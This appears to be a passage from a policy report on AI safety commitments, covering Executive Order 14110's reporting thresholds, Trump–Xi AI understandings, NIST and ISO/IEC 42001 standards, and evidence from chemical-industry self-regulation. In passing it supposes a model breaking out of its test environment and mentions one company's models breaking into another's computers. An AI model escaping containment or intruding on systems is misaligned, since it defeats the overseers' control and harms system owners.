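| A £750 million supercomputer in Edinburgh | Ministers had cancelled an earlier version in August 2024 | The decision to revive it |
| AI Growth Zones and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies | Nothing under those names | Probably a lot |

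Isambard-AI accounts for nearly all of the tenfold rise in computing power, but it fulfils a promise made before the plan. The zones and the Sovereign AI Unit are better candidates for changes the plan caused, because both come from its recommendations. The government has committed up to £500 million to the unit.

It is harder to tell why the government reversed its cancellation of the Edinburgh project. It did so five months after publishing a plan that called for much more public computing power, so the plan may have helped. But Scottish politicians and scientists had also objected loudly to the cancellation.

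Another weakness of the recommendation on the AI Security Institute was that the government could comply by continuing its existing support. The later budget gives outsiders more to check. According to the January update, the institute has over 100 researchers and has tested 30 frontier models. It would be more informative to know how many models it could not test, how many tests took place before release, and what developers changed as a result.

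The *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) would have been the natural place to separate new work from old. When a government accepts a plan, it could mark each recommendation as new, expanded or already under way, and then report on the three groups separately. This would make its first-year score more believable, though less impressive.

### The precise order that lasted fifteen months

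The strongest American commitment on frontier AI was a reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and which is no longer in force. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and how the model had performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

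The order also covered computing clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would need just under 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The government would therefore have known who had the equipment to train a reportable model as well as who was training one.

The order did better than most company frameworks on the five elements of a testable commitment. It stated a threshold and a trigger, the duty to report. It partly stated an evaluation, because companies had to share their test results but could choose many of the tests themselves. The outside check was also partial, since the government received the results but had no general right to test models. The order had some enforcement because it rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law with penalties for companies that wilfully refuse to supply information.

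Biden's executive order on AI seems to have had an effect. In January 2024 his administration announced that the Commerce Department had begun using the 1950 Defense Production Act to demand reports from AI developers. In September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring reports every three months, but it didn't finish the rule before Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

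The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the executive order, calling it an obstacle to innovation. Opponents objected to the duty itself, so better wording would not have prevented the repeal. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, whereas repealing a law takes a vote in Congress. The much vaguer White House pledges of 2023 formally outlasted the order, partly because they required so little that nobody needed to repeal them.

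Parts of the order survived in other forms. California adopted the same threshold in its frontier AI law, which no president can revoke. The Trump administration kept the institute that Biden's officials had set up to test models, renamed it CAISI, and gave it much of the safety work in the 2025 plan. But the plan does not restore the duty to report. AGORA's database entry *2025 AI Action Plan* classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government rather than to private companies.

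### Trump and Xi on guardrails and human control

The most consequential promises of autumn 2026 came from conversations between Trump and Xi, and their governments wrote down only some of what the two leaders reportedly agreed. Neither side's official account of their May summit in Beijing had mentioned technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

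U.S. and Chinese officials held a first AI dialogue (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*) just before Xi visited Washington in September. On the second day of the visit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (Naharnet, 2026, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*).

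Two days later, both governments announced more specific plans. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House gave nearly the same timing for the dialogue, "by November", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

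Even then, the two accounts didn't fully match. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese list, published the same day, uses "AI" throughout. The difference in name matters little, but it shows why one government's description of an agreement is weak evidence of what the other accepted.

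The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on some guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum guardrails" and the columnist Catherine Thorbecke calls them "joint guardrails", but neither report lists any. Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), so he may have meant something very limited.

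The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but doesn't mention guardrails. It presents this as Xi's own view, whereas it says "the two sides agreed" on a plan for the wider relationship. Xi had already taken the same message to Washington in September (Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*).

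A day later the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a third understanding in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that they must be involved before a "major military operation". A warship's defence system that shoots down a missile without waiting for the crew would break the first version but probably not the second.

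| Subject | What the governments wrote down | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | Both announced it, with a meeting due in November | The agenda, and any duty to reach a result |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Both announced it | When it opens, which incidents count, and how quickly a country must report them |
| Guardrails (November) | Nothing in China's account; Trump described them aloud | What the guardrails are |
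| Human control of AI (November) | China recorded it as Xi's view | Whether Trump agreed, and what counts as control |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Nothing in China's account; Bessent described it aloud | Which decisions it covers, and how either side could check |

The September items are modest process commitments, but an outsider can test them by checking whether officials met in November and whether the channel exists. The November statements can't be tested this way. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. Compliance would be difficult to check even if the text were clear, because a country would have to show a rival how its weapons make decisions.

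Still, the United States and China have put a similar promise in writing before. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their official accounts. That promise had no means of verification either, but it covered one identifiable decision, and neither side could later deny having accepted it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the understanding that Bessent described in writing too.

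## Technical standards and codes of conduct

Laws and national strategies often leave the technical details to standards bodies. The standards that matter most for AI are the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the standards that European bodies are writing for the EU's AI Act. All of these are recent, and there are few frontier AI companies to compare, so the best evidence on whether such documents change behaviour comes from older industries, especially chemicals.

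### NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standards

NIST's framework, published in January 2023, groups its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It advises companies to decide who is responsible for AI risks, work out how people will use a system, test it, and act on what they learn. It also advises them to stop developing and deploying a system whose risks are unacceptable. But each organisation decides how much risk to accept, and nobody checks how much of the advice a company has adopted when it says it uses the framework.

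Other laws can give this advice some legal force. Under a Texas law in effect since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review may have a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI. Because the guidance is a list of suggestions, a court would have to decide what counts as substantial compliance.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, contains requirements, so an auditor can certify that a company meets them. The company must adopt an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself, and have its top management review the results. The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

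The European standards have a closer link to the law. The European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Once the Commission lists one of these "harmonised" standards in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the AI Act. The standards apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, whereas the code of practice covers the most advanced general-purpose models.

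CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver the standards by April 2025. The first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation that October, and the two organisations then aimed to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because companies had no finished standards to follow.

| Element | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | European standards, with the AI Act |
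|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Absent: each organisation chooses how much risk to accept | Absent: the company sets its own risk criteria | Partly stated: the Act lists high-risk uses, but the provider judges what remaining risk is acceptable |
| Evaluation | Partly stated: advice on testing, with the method left open | Partly stated: risk and impact assessments, with the method left open | Partly stated: tests against measures the provider defines in advance |
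| Trigger | Partly stated: advice to stop if risk is "unacceptable" | Partly stated: the company must treat risks and correct failures | Stated: a provider may not sell a system that breaks the requirements |
| Outside check | Absent | Partly stated: an auditor the company pays, whose full report stays private | Partly stated: many providers assess themselves, but authorities can investigate |
| Enforcement | Absent | Stated: the auditor can withdraw the certificate | Stated: fines and removal from the market |

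### What a certificate covers

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the auditing firm Schellman. A company seeking one first decides which products and activities the certificate will cover. It then reviews the standard's 38 controls, such as keeping records of how it tests its systems, and justifies leaving any out.

The audit has two stages. The auditor first reads the company's policies and procedures, then interviews staff and examines records to see whether people follow them. The company must correct any major failure before it gets the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

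Suppose a company's procedure requires staff to test every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and a manager to sign the results. The company has released 20 models. An auditor picks five at random and finds a signed report for each. That is reasonable evidence that the company usually follows its procedure. But if three of the 20 reports were missing, a sample of five would miss all three gaps about 40% of the time.

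It is much weaker evidence about the models. The auditor hasn't attacked any of them and doesn't have to decide whether the cyber test was hard enough. If one of the models broke out of its test environment the following week, the auditor's conclusion about the management system could still be correct.

Anthropic's certificate would normally run until January 2028. While certified, the company has gone eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers and has dropped its promise to pause. Neither event necessarily breaks the standard, which doesn't specify how well a classifier must work or prevent a company from changing its safety policy. It does require a company to correct any failure it finds. The public could learn more from the auditors that six AI companies promised to hire by the end of 2026 than from a certificate, but only if those auditors test the safeguards as well as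 check the paperwork.

A certificate is still useful to some buyers, such as a hospital that wants to know that someone at a small AI company is responsible for handling complaints and keeping records. But the hospital shouldn't treat the certificate as a safety test of the company's software.

### Company frameworks beside risk-management standards

AI companies' safety frameworks have almost the opposite strengths. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Oxford, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international risk management standards. It focused on ISO 31000, which any organisation can use, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI. It mostly left out ISO/IEC 42001 because risk management is only one part of what that standard covers.

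The company frameworks are more specific about frontier AI. They name dangers and set capability thresholds. Some also include outside testing and channels for reporting serious incidents, which general risk-management standards rarely cover.

The standards call for more explanation than company frameworks do. A company framework might require stronger safeguards once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Under the standards' approach, the company would also explain why it set the threshold there, how likely and how severe the harm would be at that point, and how uncertain its estimates were. Ziosi and colleagues also recommend that companies make thresholds comparable across dangers. OpenAI, for example, uses "High" for both biological and cyber capabilities, and a reader would reasonably want to know whether the two represent similar levels of risk.

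The standards also emphasise giving staff enough resources to manage risk, which most of the frameworks treat vaguely or omit. This matters because a company can withhold those resources, as OpenAI reportedly did when it kept refusing its superalignment team's requests for chips.

Combining the two would help, but it would leave some problems unsolved. ISO reviews its standards about every five years, while Anthropic revised its safety policy four times between April and July 2026. The older standards also let organisations choose their own risk criteria, so a company could adopt them and still justify a very high tolerance for risk. The study also compares documents and doesn't measure results. Ziosi and colleagues point out that high-stakes industries have used such standards for decades, but to show that a standard made anyone safer, we would need to know what happened in similar organisations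 without it.

### An ethics code in a randomised experiment

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and says the code should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether the code changes such decisions among 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

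Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group read that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. The other read that it was built on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code, and could open the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 situations that required a decision, such as whether to copy the company's source code to a personal drive to work at home. For each, they could choose one of two actions or say they were unsure.

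The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less during official tests. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 (43%) were willing to write software to evade a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't (38%).

This is good evidence against a large effect, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. With groups of 49 and 56 professionals, a single comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 27 percentage points. In one situation about intellectual property, 71% of professionals with the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those without it. A gap that size would arise by chance only about once in 40 comparisons, but it is much less surprising among 11, and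 it wasn't significant after McNamara and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

The comparison group had also just read that its employer cared about ethics. The experiment therefore tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general appeal, not whether a code is better than no ethical guidance at all. It also measured what people said they would do. A developer at a real company might be more willing to refuse an order if she could point to a published code, or less willing if she could lose her job for refusing.

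McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect. Their study adapted the method of one of those two, which had used business students.

They also noticed that 19 of their 63 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and that none of those 19 would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers suggest that teaching developers about real scandals might work better than giving them principles. This is plausible but less certain than the main result, because the researchers did not randomly assign students to know about Volkswagen, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

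### Responsible Care

A code for companies has an advantage over one for individuals, because managers control budgets and can change how a factory works. The US chemical industry adopted such a code, Responsible Care, in the late 1980s, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public tended to blame the whole industry for one company's accident, and the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

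Members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices. Most were process commitments. For instance, companies had to keep reducing waste but chose their own targets, and a programme to use less office paper could count. Companies also assessed their own progress. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it never did.

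King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They studied 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies; 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. US law already required the facilities to report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox weighted these emissions by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and type of business.

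Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. Total toxic emissions in the industry fell by nearly half during the period, so the programme would have looked like a success without this comparison. A member could have cut its emissions a great deal and truthfully reported progress under the code while similar companies outside the programme were improving faster.

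The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. But that method relies on companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, and few did. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

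Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants over a longer period, 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Because companies chose whether to join, one of their methods predicted membership from the characteristics of a company's other plants. This works only if those characteristics have no separate connection with pollution at the plant in question. But a company's plants may well share problems such as careless management, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

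Membership could make pollution worse if it reduced pressure from outsiders. King and Lenox compare the code to a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies harder to tell apart. There is some evidence that government inspectors put less pressure on members. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members had fewer planned safety inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones, though their overall chance of an inspection wasn't lower.

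The programme seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. A different method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, estimated that membership prevented only 0.66 per 100. If both figures refer to the same starting rate, the second is a fall of about 15%. Both estimates show a reduction, but its size depends heavily on the method.

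Companies have stronger reasons of their own to prevent accidents than to reduce legal pollution, because an explosion can destroy a plant and kill its staff. Advice on preventing explosions is useful even to a company that doesn't care about the code. Similarly, AI companies did best on the parts of the 2023 White House pledge that suited their businesses. Neither case proves that self-interest was the reason.

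### Adding outside auditors

The industry replied to King and Lenox that the programme had changed. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council, as the association was now called, said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. The council also decided to require independent certification of members' management systems. Certification started in 2005, and every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007.

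The new rule applied to members but not to other chemical companies, so researchers could compare the change in each group, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose members' average emissions fall from 100 to 80 after the audits begin, while non-members' fall from 90 to 70. Both fall by 20, so the estimated effect of the audits is zero, even though members' emissions fall by a fifth.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) applied this method to 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) applied it to accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically significant effect.

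Both studies could have missed a small benefit, particularly the second, because accidents are rare. The method also assumes that members and non-members would have followed similar trends without the audits. Still, these results cast serious doubt on the idea that outside audits are enough to make a voluntary programme work.

One explanation is that auditors did not hold companies to a set level of emissions. An earlier draft, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013), explains that a company only had to show that it had a management system and was making progress. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same limitation. Another explanation is that auditors may have been checking work that companies outside the programme also had to do, because laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's activities by 2002, up from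 13% in 1988.

### ISO 14001 and the Clean Air Act

The council modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that has had better results. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied 3,709 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, only 151 of which had an ISO 14001 certificate by December 2001. It measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as breaking the rules.

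They estimated that certification reduced this share by about seven percentage points, or about 25 days a year. The simple difference between the groups was only about four days a year. Certified facilities broke the rules 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%.

Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the statistical model. Facilities were more likely to seek a certificate if they had middling records rather than perfect or terrible ones, or if inspectors visited them often. The model adjusts for such differences and implies that the certified facilities would have broken the rules about 19% of the time without their certificates. That may be right, but it depends on the model's assumptions about why facilities joined. One is that a facility's emissions in 1995–96 affected its later compliance only by influencing whether it joined.

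The study has two smaller problems. Potoski and Prakash counted a facility as certified if it had a certificate by the end of 2001, so a facility certified late that year could get credit for good behaviour in early 2000. They also give 11.4% as the average for both all facilities and the certified ones, which can't be right if the other 96% averaged 12.5%.

Potoski and Prakash tried several other statistical models and again found that certified facilities complied better with clean air rules. Many of these rules concern equipment and record-keeping, so a facility can comply better without polluting less. Their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, concludes that certified facilities do pollute less on average. Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, found a narrower benefit among US makers of transport equipment. Certification reduced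 on-site toxic releases at the most polluting tenth of facilities, but did not reduce off-site releases.

*Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 94 studies and warned that researchers' similar methods tended to produce predictable and optimistic results. *ISO 14001, EMAS and environmental performance* (Erauskin-Tolosa, Zubeltzu-Jaka and colleagues, 2020) still described the findings of such research as "scattered and inconclusive".

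Newer studies are more positive, but not much better at showing whether certification caused the improvements. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) links wider adoption of ISO 14001 to lower energy use and greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2026 Estonia's standards body, EVS, publicised preliminary research from its Canadian counterpart covering 83 countries. EVS's *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026) reports that a 1% rise in certificates was associated with a 0.14% fall in emissions per unit of economic output. If certificates caused the fall, doubling their number would reduce emissions per unit of output by about 9%. But countries where companies buy more certificates may also be closing coal plants or moving towards service industries. Standards bodies also have an interest in showing that their standards work.

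### Why some programmes did better

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the US nuclear industry set up to improve safety at its plants. INPO inspects its members. It has twice passed its findings to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission then ordered a shutdown.

| Programme | Who checks | What a company risks | Results |
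|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Mainly the company itself | Expulsion, which never happened | No benefit for pollution, and possibly harm; fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Independent auditors | Loss of certification or membership | No clear effect of the audits on pollution or accidents |
| ISO 14001 | Usually independent auditors | Loss of the certificate | Better compliance with the law in one large study; mixed evidence on pollution |
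| INPO | Inspectors from the industry's own institute | Referral to a regulator that can close the plant | A detailed case study judged it highly successful, but had no comparison group |

Outside audits alone don't explain the pattern, because Responsible Care had them from 2005 and ISO 14001 had them throughout. Potoski and Prakash conjecture that ISO 14001's audits prevented companies from deliberately neglecting their duties, but they had no direct evidence for this.

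The value of the certificate may partly explain the difference. ISO 14001 was optional and few US facilities had it, so certification could help a facility stand out to regulators and business customers. The chemical association required every member to get certified, including reluctant ones, so the certificate distinguished them less. The outcome measured may also matter, because Potoski and Prakash looked at whether facilities obeyed laws that inspectors already enforced. A good management system helps a company avoid breaking such laws by mistake, but may do little about legal pollution that is expensive to reduce.

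INPO had a powerful regulator behind it, so its apparent success fits the view that sanctions matter. King and Lenox suggest that "informed outsiders" may need to administer penalties. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, have impartial checks, and give members a way to revise the rules. These are sensible readings of the cases, but no study here changed the penalties while keeping everything else the same. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry.

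### How far this applies to AI companies

AI companies share a reputation, as chemical companies did after Bhopal. When one company's models break into another's computers, the public may become more suspicious of all AI companies, which gives the leading developers a reason to restrain the careless ones. There are also few leading developers, just as there are few companies in the nuclear industry, so they can watch each other more easily than 1,500 chemical companies could.

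The most important difference between AI and nuclear power is competition. Government regulation limited competition between nuclear companies, so a company that spent more on safety was unlikely to lose customers to a rival. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping its promise to pause. Antitrust law also limits how far an industry body can punish a member, so effective penalties would probably have to come from governments. The EU's AI Office, which can order a model off the market, comes closest to the nuclear regulator's role.

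The chemical industry's experience also suggests a danger in how the EU treats its code of practice. Companies that don't sign the code may get more requests for information, so signing could reduce the scrutiny a company faces. That saves a small regulator time if signatories are safer. But if the companies that sign are those that most need protection from scrutiny, as seems to have happened with Responsible Care, the regulator will focus on the wrong companies. Inspecting some signatories at random would reduce this risk and show whether signing is a reliable indicator of safety.

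It will be much harder to find out whether an AI programme works. With only six companies, three of which adopt a standard, the clearest possible result would be that all three improve more than any of the others. Luck alone would produce that result one time in 20. The chemical studies also relied on public emissions data that every large plant had to report, whether or not it belonged to Responsible Care. AI companies' incident reports are confidential, so outsiders can't yet make even simple comparisons between companies.

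Because there are few companies to compare, researchers could compare products within each one. If a company brought half its products, chosen at random, under ISO/IEC 42001 a year before the rest, a researcher could compare how often each group's safeguards failed during that year. The company would have to define a failure in advance, record failures in the same way for both groups, and let someone else publish the result.
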